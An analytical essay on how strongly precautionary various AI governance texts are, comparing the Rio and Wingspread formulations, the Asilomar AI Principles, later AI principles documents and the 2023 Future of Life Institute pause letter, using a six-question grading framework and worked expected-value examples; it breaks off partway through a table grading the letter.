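# How Precautionary Are Proposals to Pause, License or Ban Advanced AI?

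## What makes a precautionary rule weak or strong

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has established how likely it is. The principle comes from environmental law, and the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* gives two early examples. A Swedish act of 1969 let the authorities restrict or ban an activity without showing that it would do damage, so long as the risk was not too remote. West Germany's clean-air law of 1970 aimed to stop harmful effects from developing at all. Governments later applied the principle to public health and consumer safety, and more recently people have applied it to artificial intelligence. From 2017 onwards, they called for caution in general terms in statements of principle. Since 2023, people have used open letters, bills and company pledges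 to propose pausing the training of the most capable systems, licensing them, or banning some of them.

Everyone behind these proposals wants caution, but "better safe than sorry" can justify either a research programme or a ban. The philosopher Per Sandin catalogued nineteen versions of the precautionary principle in 1999, and this variety causes problems in practice. Chris Tollefson, in a chapter of Ingelson's *Environment in the Courtroom*, describes a water-licensing case in which the Environmental Appeal Board of British Columbia declined to apply the principle, partly because several versions existed and no statute specified which one to use.

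Precautionary rules are usually classed as weak or strong. Under a weak rule, uncertainty about a harm is not by itself a reason to do nothing. A strong rule forbids an activity until its proponent has shown that it is safe enough. The standard examples are two short texts from the 1990s, and a few phrases distinguish them.

### Rio and Wingspread

Governments adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* at the 1992 Earth Summit. Its Principle 15 covers "threats of serious or irreversible damage", which excludes harms that are both minor and reversible. Where such a threat exists, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" measures against environmental degradation.

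Principle 15 prohibits states from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone action. A minister who declines to restrict a pesticide because the restriction costs too much, or because voters would hate it, does not breach the principle. She breaches it only by arguing that the science is not settled yet. Even that argument is prohibited only against "cost-effective" measures, and states apply the whole approach "according to their capabilities", so a poor country is obliged to do less than a rich one. The wording does not assign the burden of proof, so a regulator that had to demonstrate danger before Rio still had to afterwards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* offers a similar reading, in which Principle 15 limits which arguments are admissible but does not itself prescribe any action.

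About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. Their statement, as published by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, says that "precautionary measures should be taken" against an activity that threatens people's health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some of the links between cause and effect. Unlike Rio, it mentions human health and does not require the harm to be "serious" or "irreversible", or the measures to be "cost-effective". "Should" is softer than Rio's "shall", but the statement calls for the measures themselves, whereas Rio rules out a reason for postponing them. The statement also says, as Rio does not, that "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", should carry the burden of proof. The pesticide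 maker therefore has to make a case, and the presumption is against the pesticide until it does.

The statement also calls for an open and democratic process and for considering every alternative, "including no action". It doesn't specify how convincing the proponent's case has to be. Critics have often assumed that the proponent must prove safety with absolute certainty, and have reasonably objected that nobody could do that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this assumption as a misconception, because the proponent only has to show safety up to some threshold, which somebody still has to choose.

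*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, by the law professor Noah Sachs (2011), is one of the few sustained legal defences of the strong version. Sachs stays close to Wingspread but restores the word "serious", so that trivial dangers don't trigger expensive measures. His version puts an activity on hold by default until its proponent shows that it can proceed safely, or at least with acceptable risk. He rejects zero-risk standards and allows that a proponent might win approval by proving that the benefits outweigh the costs. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objected that strong precaution forbids every course of action, including inaction. He does not object to the weaker Rio version, which Sachs quotes him calling a truism.

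### Six questions to put to a rule

Sandin compared versions of the precautionary principle by breaking each into four dimensions: the threat, the uncertainty about it, the action, and the command, meaning how binding the action is. Tollefson uses this scheme to compare Rio and Wingspread. It works well for showing differences such as "shall not" versus "should", but it leaves out who must prove what, which is the largest difference between Rio and Wingspread.

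Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, ranked four versions of the precautionary principle from weakest to strongest. The weakest, non-preclusion, is roughly the Rio Declaration's principle that uncertainty does not rule out regulation. The second requires a margin of safety, which keeps an activity well below the level at which anyone has observed harm. Toxicologists, for example, set limits for people by dividing the dose that animals tolerate, usually by 100. The third requires the best available technology, and the fourth prohibits the activity. The proponent can avoid either of these last two requirements by showing that there is no appreciable risk. Stewart called the strong versions conceptually unsound and thought they would leave society worse off, although he wanted regulators to give weight to people's aversion to large harms and to the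 value of learning more before a risky activity starts.

The ladder is handy, but it ties together things that come apart in actual rules. A legislature can put the burden on the company and then ask for nothing worse than a label. So it is better to take a rule to pieces and ask six questions:

1. What sets the measure off? This is the trigger: a piece of evidence, an event, or simply the size of a project.
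2. How bad must the harm be? The harm threshold fixes how severe, widespread or irreversible a harm has to be before the rule covers it.
3. What does the rule permit or require? The remedy may be study, disclosure, testing, a pause or a ban.
4. Who has to make the case? The burden of proof lies either with the developer, who must show safety, or with the regulator, who must show danger.
5. How convincing must the case be? Standards of proof run from something like "reasonable care" up to "beyond a reasonable doubt".
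6. What ends the measure? This is the lifting condition.

Trigger, threshold and remedy depend on each other. The economist Alan Randall expresses this as a formula, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy: given evidence stronger than E of a threat worse than T, respond with a remedy more potent than R. He adds that a remedy needs less evidence behind it if it also produces knowledge. A compulsory test can therefore be justified on weaker evidence than a ban, because the test will show whether the worry was well founded. Some scientific examination must still come first, according to the OECD, which says the precautionary principle does not apply to hypothetical effects or imaginary risks.

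People confuse burden and standard more than any other pair. American chemicals law shows the effect of the burden alone. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, as it stood when Sachs wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical, whereas a drug company has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new drug. As a result, Sachs reports, there were no basic toxicity data for the vast majority of the chemicals in cookware, toys and food packaging. One would expect this, because firms have no reason to collect evidence unless they lose without it.

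The condition for lifting a precautionary measure gets the least attention, and neither Rio nor Wingspread includes one. The European Commission's 2000 guidance on the principle does. As the OECD summarises it, a measure stays in force while the scientific data remain incomplete or inconclusive, research continues in the meantime, and the authorities review the measure as results come in. Critics answer that this assumes such decisions are easy to reverse, when a technology may remain stigmatised long after research has found it safe. For chemicals, Sachs proposes something narrower that he calls "offramps", which would let a manufacturer keep a hazardous product on the market if it can demonstrate a safe way to use it.

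### Precaution, prevention and expected value

A rule against a harm that people already understand is preventive rather than precautionary. For example, limiting exposure to asbestos was prevention once doctors had established that it causes lung disease, but would have been precaution earlier, when reports were worrying but inconclusive. The economists Gollier and Treich, whom the OECD cites, describe prevention as managing a risk and precaution as managing the wait for better information. The boundary is blurry because science always leaves some doubt, and new evidence can move a proposal across it even if the proposal's text stays the same.

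Expected-value risk management multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and picks the option with the largest total. An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how far this can diverge from a very cautious rule. Suppose a cautious option is worth 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while a bolder option is worth 15 in the first and 5 in the second. Maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes, favors the cautious option because 6 is more than 5. But if the first scenario has a probability of 0.99, the cautious option has an expected value of 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 6 = 6.99, and the bold one 0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 5 = 14.90, which makes maximin's choice look absurd. The cautious option has the higher expected value only if the probability of the first scenario is less than one in nine.

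Expected-value reasoning can justify caution, because a large enough loss will dominate the calculation even at a low probability. But the calculation needs a probability, and for some threats nobody has a reliable one. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that ignoring probabilities is reasonable when four conditions hold: there are no reliable estimates, the people choosing care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes, and the bad outcomes are realistic. These conditions are demanding. Someone who expects great benefits from a technology will deny the one about gains, and the argument then shifts from precaution to what the technology is worth.

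### Pauses, licences, red lines and compute thresholds

A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary stop to a defined activity. Companies can agree to one, or a law can impose it. How strong a pause is depends on which activity stops (training new models, say, or only releasing them) and what allows it to start again. A pause with no condition for lifting it is hard to tell from a ban. The 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause can be graded on both points.

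Licensing makes an activity illegal until an authority approves it. The applicant bears the burden of proof, which is why Sachs can cite drug approval, and licensing and permit schemes generally, as examples of strong precaution already in American law. How strict a licence is depends almost entirely on the standard of proof the applicant must meet. If the authority approves every complete form, the scheme is in effect only a registry.

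A red line is a fixed prohibition on some use or behaviour of AI. It allows no case-by-case exceptions, so a developer cannot get an exemption by offering better evidence of safety. Someone must still establish whether a given system has crossed the line, and if the line is vague, that question can be as open as any licensing dispute.

A compute threshold determines which models a rule applies to, unlike a pause, a licence or a red line, which are remedies. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. (FLOPS, with a final S, usually means operations per second.) A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters (the internal values that training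 adjusts) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Lawmakers like to use training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it against the hardware and running time. But compute is only a proxy for danger. As engineers find more efficient methods, a model can reach the same ability with fewer calculations, and a fixed threshold begins to miss the kind of systems its drafters meant to cover.

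### Grading an invented rule

Suppose a law required anyone who offers the public a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to attach a warning notice to it. The requirement would end once the developer showed a national agency that, more likely than not, the model doesn't substantially help a user trying to kill a thousand or more people.

| Question | Under the invented rule | Grade |
|---|---|---|
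| Trigger | The size of the training run, with no evidence of danger | Strong |
| Harm threshold | Help with killing a thousand people or more | Weak, since nearly every other harm falls outside |
| Remedy | A warning notice, while sales continue | Weak |
| Burden of proof | On the developer | Strong |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Middling on paper |
| Lifting condition | The agency accepts the evidence | Fairly strong, since the notice never expires by itself |

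A newspaper could truthfully report that the rule makes AI developers prove their models safe, even though a company could comply by printing a label. The rule is strong on burden of proof, narrow in the harms it covers and mild in its remedy. Averaging its six grades would give something like "moderate", which describes no part of it. Real cases look like this too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that when the philosopher Daniel Steel went through supposed examples of excessive precaution, one of them was a warning label on American products containing saccharin.

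The grades also affect one another. A "more likely than not" standard would be unremarkable in a rule about billing errors, but here it would oblige the agency to remove the notice from a model with a 40 per cent chance of helping a mass killer.

If the burden and standard of proof stay the same but the remedy changes, so that the developer may not sell the model until the agency accepts its evidence, the rule becomes a licensing law. If the standard is then raised to "beyond a reasonable doubt", the developer has to rule out substantial help to any user, by any route. It is not obvious that anyone knows how to do that for a general-purpose model. If nobody does, the rule is a ban, even if it doesn't use the word.

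## Caution clauses in AI principles, 2017 to 2022

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are among the earliest and best-known guidelines for developing AI. They consist of 23 short clauses, and four of the clauses on longer-term issues deal with caution. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that tries to steer technology away from large-scale risks, drew them up around a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk whose founders took part, reports that people were signing them by the end of that month.

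The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar AI Principles were drafted. The organisers gathered opinions on how to manage AI from existing reports and merged those that overlapped. They surveyed attendees before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups reworked the clauses, sometimes writing several versions of one, and a final survey measured support for each version. The final list contains only clauses that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

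That rule probably shaped the wording. Slightly more than a tenth of those present could block any clause, so a call to halt some line of research would have had little chance of passing. People with very different views could accept the clauses that passed.

### What the Asilomar clauses ask for

Capability Caution has the most precautionary name of the four but the least to do with action. It states that, because experts do not agree, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". While experts disagree, anyone who insists that machines will never outthink people breaches the clause, but a laboratory that trains the largest model it can afford does not. Rio's Principle 15 also restricts reasoning, but it applies to decisions about whether to postpone a protective measure, whereas Capability Caution is not tied to any measure.

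For *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) interviewed signatories for the institute and found that they drew quite different lessons from the clause. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared AI safety to cryptography, where designers plan for the worst case. He would assume that AI will become maximally capable and prepare for that, because "If we are wrong we will still be in great shape." This is a precautionary rule, though it ignores what the preparations would cost. Guruduth Banavar of IBM Research supported the clause because he didn't want artificial limits on how advanced AI can be. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a scientist, but disliked the hint that superhuman AI was imminent, which he thought distracted from job losses and terrorism. Conn takes the clause to mean that it is safer to assume there are no upper limits,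 and that "we need to plan accordingly". But Conn adds the planning, and treats not assuming a limit as if it were the same as assuming there is none.

The Importance clause asks people to plan for advanced AI and manage it "with commensurate care and resources" because it "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth". The possibility of such a change is enough to trigger the clause, which is a very low bar. But a profound change may be a good one, so the clause has no harm threshold, and "care and resources" could mean a research grant. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, told Conn (2017), in *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History*, that the clause would apply equally well to the steam engine or any other technology that changes society.

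The Recursive Self-Improvement clause comes closest to a precautionary rule. A system improves itself recursively when it makes a better version of itself, which then makes the next one, so that each round may go faster than the last. The clause requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve themselves recursively, or to copy themselves, in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". The requirement depends on the system's design and needs no prior evidence of harm. It also uses "must", where the Importance clause uses "should". But the clause doesn't define "strict", specify who checks compliance, or forbid anyone to build such a system. It also covers only systems *designed* to improve or copy themselves, so a developer whose general-purpose model turned out to be good at AI research could argue that the clause doesn't apply.

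Two more clauses look like conditions on development. The first is that AI systems should be safe, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible", which exempts developers from verifying safety where that is hardest. The second is that superintelligence should be developed "only" in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. This restricts a project's purpose, so a well-meaning project with no safety evidence would meet it.

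The Risks clause covers "especially catastrophic or existential risks" and demands "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". If "expected impact" has its usual technical sense, this is an expected-value rule, so the effort required doubles when the probability doubles. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, complained to Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, that "commensurate" could refer to the probability, the damage or the expected utility, and that these might lead to different conclusions. Even on the technical reading, the clause is hard to apply when nobody knows the probability.

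### When the probability could be 0.01 or 10 per cent

Suppose an AI system might cause an accident that kills a million people, and experts put the probability between 0.01 and 10 per cent. The expected loss is then between 100 deaths (0.0001 × 1,000,000) and 100,000 deaths (0.1 × 1,000,000). If a government will spend $10 million to prevent one death, a commensurate effort would cost between $1 billion and $1 trillion.

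Suppose a safeguard costs $300 billion and removes the risk completely. It is worth buying if the probability is above 3 per cent, because 0.03 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $300 billion. Some of the experts' estimates are above 3 per cent and some are below.

Averaging over the range doesn't settle whether to buy the safeguard, because there is more than one reasonable way to average. Someone who treats every probability in the range as equally likely gets a mean of about 5 per cent and buys it. Someone who treats each tenfold step (0.01 to 0.1 per cent, 0.1 to 1, and 1 to 10) as equally likely gets a mean of about 1.4 per cent and doesn't. Both are following the Risks clause. A committed expected-value reasoner can fairly reply that one has to pick a distribution, but that choice then decides whether to buy the safeguard, and the clause gives no guidance on making it.

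A precautionary rule can avoid the choice. For example, a rule could require the developer to install the safeguard when an accident could kill a million people, unless the developer shows that the probability is below 0.1 per cent. The experts' range goes up to 10 per cent, so the developer would have to install it, wherever in the range the true probability lies. If research later brought the top of the range below 0.1 per cent, the duty would end. Rio's weak version would do much less. A government could not cite the width of the range as a reason to wait, but it could still say that spending $300 billion is not cost-effective.

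The definite answer may be expensive. If the true probability is 0.01 per cent, society has spent $300 billion to avert 100 expected deaths, or $3 billion per death. Someone also had to choose the 0.1 per cent threshold.

Lin, one of Conn's interviewees, raised a further problem with the clause. He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world but had a probability of only 0.000001 per cent, and worried that such large stakes "might break the math". The expected loss depends on whether future people are counted. With only the eight billion people now alive, it is 80 deaths, which is not overwhelming. Adding a trillion future people whom the catastrophe would prevent from living raises the expected loss to about 10,000 lives.

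Nate Soares, then the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, thought the clause left out tractability. He thought people should give a risk attention in proportion to how much good that attention will do. I find it hard to disagree, and the example supports him. A $300 billion safeguard that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth buying only if the probability were above 30 per cent, which is outside the experts' range. Soares offered a replacement "that has more teeth", in which developing such machines "calls for extraordinary care", but even this version requires no test or approval.

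### Caution in five other documents

Other bodies wrote their own principles in the same years. On 16 February 2017, a month after the conference, the European Parliament passed its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which asked the European Commission to propose legislation. The Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the vote as 451 to 138, while EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives it as 396 to 123. The Montréal Declaration (2018) grew out of deliberations among citizens, experts and officials, and OpenAI published its Charter the same year. Governments followed with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

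| Document | Trigger | What it requires | Of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | Robotics research, and any test in a real environment | Proportionate precautions, and an ethics committee's approval before the test | Researchers and designers |
| Montréal Declaration | Putting an AI system on the market, or highly probable misuse | Strict safety requirements and tests, or limits on open access | Everyone involved in AI development |
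| OpenAI Charter | A careful rival close to building AGI | Stop competing and help the rival | OpenAI |
| OECD | Developing or running any AI system | No "unreasonable safety risk", and continuous risk management | Organisations and people active in the system's life |
| UNESCO | Possible harm to people, society or the environment | Risk assessment and measures to prevent the harm | Member states, and those who build or use AI |

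The European Parliament's resolution calls for robots and AI to reach the market "after appropriate safety evaluations in compliance with the precautionary principle", and under an annexed code of conduct, robotics engineers should follow the principle in their research. Neither passage defines the principle or specifies which of Sandin's nineteen versions applies. The annex also contains a more demanding model "licence" that puts the burden of proof on designers. They should get a research ethics committee to approve any real-world trial of a robot, and may not deploy one without safeguarding its safety and reversibility.

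But the code is voluntary, and the Commission could reject the whole resolution if it gave reasons, as EU Reporter noted. The resolution lists "at least a minor physical support" among a smart robot's characteristics, so a chatbot would not qualify. According to its preamble, rules on liability and transparency must not affect research and innovation in robotics.

The Montréal Declaration includes caution among its ten principles, although it was not among the seven values from which the consultation started. The declaration's testing requirement is fairly strong. Before anyone puts an AI system on the market, even free of charge, the system must meet "strict reliability, security, and integrity requirements", and public authorities must have access to the tests. However, no authority has to approve the results. The rule on misuse is much weaker. Under it, restricting open access to an algorithm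 is prudent when misuse both endangers public health or safety and "has a high probability of occurrence". A 10 per cent chance that someone will use a system to kill a million people is arguably not a high probability, so the rule might not recommend even this modest limit. The rule also does not cover harms of unknown likelihood, which are precaution's main concern.

OpenAI's Charter commits the company to a drastic step under an odd condition. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise addresses the worry that a close race would leave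 no time for safety work, and a competitor dropping out does relieve that pressure.

The promise therefore depends on a rival's prospects, not on evidence of harm. Alarming test results in the company's own laboratory would not trigger it, and neither would a reckless rival, since the promise covers only careful ones. The company also judges for itself whether the condition is met. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* and ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, the company's 2026 principles omit the promise.

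The OECD asks that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk is acceptable. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* refers to existing law, such as consumer protection, for how much, and leaves governments to decide how far that law applies to AI. Consumer law works reasonably well for faulty products with a record of past accidents, but it is less useful for a harm that has never happened. American chemicals law used nearly the same phrase and required the regulator to prove the danger; the OECD text doesn't assign the burden of proof to anyone. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks "causing undue harm". OECD recommendations are political commitments and are not legally binding.

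UNESCO's text is also non-binding, but a passage in its chapter on the environment goes further than the OECD's text. There, UNESCO asks for evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that safeguards justify its use, and favours the precautionary principle where nobody can supply that evidence. This comes close to Wingspread, since missing evidence counts against the application. UNESCO also rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, a precedent that later advocates of bans could cite.

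The six documents contain mostly weak precaution. They recommend taking uncertain risks seriously and managing them, but rarely specify who must prove what. The stronger passages, on ethics committees, tests before sale and missing evidence, are all in unenforceable texts, and none of them sets a standard of proof.

Later authors borrowed the general phrases more readily than the demanding ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quotes the Importance clause, says that "this level of planning and management is not happening", and cites the OECD's safety clause in a footnote. ETO AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) records a California resolution from the same year that recites the Asilomar principles. The institute's position has since become stricter. Under the Risks clause, a developer could keep building a dangerous system if it put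 enough effort into mitigation. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) opposes any development of AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity.

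## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the most capable language model on the market. A company could visibly refuse this request, whereas almost any company could claim to satisfy the Asilomar principles' calls for care.

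Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. The other signatories first saw the letter when asked to sign it, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter contains several standards of caution that don't fit together very well.

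### What the letter counts as a danger

The letter opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks", which requires only that the risks be possible. Its footnotes cite twelve books and papers in support, from a study of which jobs language models might affect to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The first paper listed is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors promptly objected to the letter. The footnotes also cite two news stories in which the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind admitted to some worry. None of these works tests a model more powerful than GPT-4, and outside researchers had no such model to test.

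The letter raises four possible harms as rhetorical questions. They are machines flooding the media with propaganda, the automation of all jobs, the creation of minds that might eventually replace humans, and the loss of control of civilisation. The evidence for these harms varies widely. People were already using AI to produce propaganda in 2023, so limiting it would be prevention, whereas a rule against losing control of civilisation to machines would be precaution because that had never happened. The Rio Declaration covers only "serious or irreversible" damage, but the letter sets no such threshold.

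After the questions, the institute adds that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This is an argument about legitimacy, so evidence of safety can't rebut it. The objection would be just as strong if a company proved that it could automate every job without an accident.

### How sure is sure enough

The letter's first test is that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. This makes not building the default, as strong precaution does. In one respect the test is stricter than the Wingspread statement, because a harmless but useless system would fail it. But the letter doesn't define "we" or "confident".

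The next sentence helps a little. Confidence must be "well justified" and must grow with "the magnitude of a system's potential effects". Suppose that people will tolerate one expected death per system, and that confidence means the probability that the worst accident doesn't happen. If that accident would kill N people, the developer needs a confidence of at least 1 − 1/N. This is 99 per cent for an accident that would kill 100 people, and 99.9999 per cent for one that would kill a million. The arithmetic is the same as under Asilomar's Risks clause, except that now the person who wants to build has to do the convincing. (Read literally, "potential effects" includes good ones, so a system that might cure cancer would need more confidence for that reason alone. The institute presumably didn't intend this.)

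Two paragraphs later, the letter changes its standard. It says laboratories and independent experts should use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Systems that follow the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The phrase comes from criminal trials, where the prosecution has to meet this standard so that courts rarely convict innocent people. The letter would require developers who want to proceed to meet it.

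"Beyond a reasonable doubt" may not be the strictest demand in the letter for the largest harms, although it sounds like it. Courts don't put a number on reasonable doubt, but suppose a juror convicts when 98 per cent sure. For an accident that would kill a million people, the remaining 2 per cent of doubt amounts to 20,000 expected deaths. Under the sliding scale, which tolerates one expected death, 98 per cent is enough only if the worst accident would kill 50 people or fewer. The reasonable-doubt standard is therefore stricter than the sliding scale for small accidents and much looser for catastrophes.

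The demand also applies to protocols rather than individual models, much like a building code, where officials approve the rules and builders then follow them. The letter does not require anyone to approve a particular model before a laboratory trains it, so the protocols would not amount to a licensing scheme.

### The footnote to "beyond a reasonable doubt"

A footnote to the phrase claims that "Ample legal precedent exists" and gives one example, the OECD's AI principles, under which systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". The institute fairly calls the principles widely adopted, since AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported their adoption. But the principles are non-binding and set no standard of proof, so they are an odd choice of legal precedent.

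The OECD's "unreasonable" describes the size of a risk, while the letter's "reasonable doubt" describes the state of the evidence. Suppose long trials have established beyond dispute that a diagnostic model misses one tumour in 10,000. If doctors miss more, the model's risk is reasonable and it meets the OECD's standard. An untested model's risk might also be tiny, but nobody could call it safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The OECD's wording doesn't settle the case of the untested model because it assigns no burden of proof.

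A charitable reader could combine the two standards by taking "safe" to mean posing no unreasonable risk and requiring the developer to establish this beyond a reasonable doubt. That rule would be coherent and easier to meet than proof of zero risk. But the letter doesn't state it, and the footnote cites a mild rule in support of one of the most demanding standards of proof in law.

The letter similarly goes beyond what OpenAI had suggested. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast their training compute grows. The institute replied, "We agree. That point is now," but then asked for a complete stop rather than review or slower growth.

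### More powerful than GPT-4

The decision to train a more powerful model is enough to trigger the pause, even without evidence that this particular model is dangerous. But there is no obvious way to measure a model's power. The Future of Life Institute wrote in the FAQ that most researchers considered total training compute "a good proxy", and that a pause could, for example, apply to training runs above some threshold, but it didn't propose a number.

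OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so a rival planning a training run of roughly the same size could not have known whether the pause applied to it. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) had to rely on an outside estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, when it reported that GPT-4 took about 700 per cent more compute than the next closest model.

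Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter was missing "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He had an obvious interest, but he was right on this point. In the same month, Meyer (2023) quoted him as saying that the era of giant models was ending and that developers would "make them better in other ways". If so, a pause triggered by model size would miss those improvements.

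Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the institute, drew a gloomier conclusion from the same trend. When Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, asked whether smaller and more efficient models encouraged him, Tegmark said they made everything scarier, like nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase. He pointed out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence can't inherently require as much hardware as AI uses today. The trend is a serious problem for a compute threshold as a long-term safeguard, although it probably wouldn't have mattered much over six months.

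### Six months, or until it is safe?

The letter asks for a pause of "at least 6 months", which the laboratories should use to write safety protocols. It doesn't specify what happens if the six months end without any protocols.

The letter's six months could be a fixed term or a minimum. If the term is fixed, laboratories may resume training in the seventh month whatever the experts have achieved. If six months is only a minimum, they must also wait until the protocols are ready, which could take decades. The two readings lead to different results only if the experts need more than six months.

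The Future of Life Institute's own explanations support reading the pause as either fixed or open-ended. In its FAQ, the institute describes a pause "for 6 months", omitting the letter's "at least". It also concedes that the necessary coordination "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hopes that the pause will help to channel political will. In a policy paper published less than two weeks later, the institute describes a pause lasting "until" laboratories have protocols to ensure that their systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt. But in the same paper it says that six months may be too short for its recommendations, and argues that a pause of that length would at least "hold the moving target still".

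Whether the pause ends after six months or only once safety is proven affects how the institute can answer the common worry that other countries would catch up. The institute replies in its FAQ that six months is too short for that. This is reasonable if the pause ends on schedule, but if it lasts until safety is proven, a rival outside the pause would have as long as the proof takes. Advocates who promise proof of safety but cite the six-month limit to dismiss foreign competition are defending two different proposals.

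The historical examples support a standard closer to proof. The FAQ cites the 1970s, when biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. At a conference at Asilomar in 1975, they prohibited some experiments and designed safety rules for the rest. Work resumed under those rules, not because a date had passed. A footnote to the letter says society has also "hit pause" on human cloning, editing heritable human genes, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. "Ban" would be a better word for some of these, such as eugenics, which few people want to resume.

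The policy paper's concrete proposals are milder than the letter's. Before anyone deploys a high-risk system, an accredited auditor would have to certify it, and the developer would have to demonstrate "appropriate measures" against risk and disclose any remaining risks "deemed tolerable". This puts the burden on the developer, but "appropriate" and "tolerable" are far weaker standards than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Governments would also make access to large amounts of compute conditional on completing a risk assessment, which is easier than passing one. The paper adds strict liability, under which the developer of a general-purpose system pays for the harm it causes even if the developer was careful. Liability applies only after harm occurs, so it gives no protection against a catastrophe after which no one could sue.

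The paper includes "beyond a reasonable doubt" in only one specific rule, which covers people such as financial advisers and lawyers, who owe special duties to their clients. An adviser who relies on AI would have to prove to that standard that the system is as loyal and careful as a human, or else be responsible for any breach.

In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that companies were accelerating "at the expense of the precautionary principle and ethics", and that nobody could be absolutely certain that such tools would never be put to catastrophic use. He combined this strongly precautionary language with expected-value reasoning, since he also wanted people to weigh all risks by "the magnitude of their impact and their estimated probability". He gave more weight to harms to people now alive than to distant harms, because the distant ones are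 less certain. The danger he called likely was misuse by malicious or careless people.

Bengio's comparisons also leave unclear who should bear the burden of proof. He cites the regulation of chemicals, aviation, drugs and cars, but Sachs showed that American rules for chemicals and drugs long put that burden on opposite sides. Bengio's remedy was a weak but urgent form of precaution, a slowdown that would give governments time to write laws. He called the hope of persuading the companies "slim".

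Other signatories were even further from demanding proof of safety. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories as part of a course at MIT. The paper was not peer-reviewed, but the interviewees approved how it represented them. Many of the 37 participants neither expected nor advocated a pause, and existential risk was not their main concern. They did agree that companies were developing and releasing advanced systems too fast. This evidence suggests that the demand for proof came mostly from the institute, and that many signatories used the letter to draw attention to their concerns.

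### Grading the letter

| Question | In the letter | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4, with no sign of danger needed | Strong, though "powerful" is vague |
| Harm threshold | None, so propaganda counts as well as loss of control | Strong |
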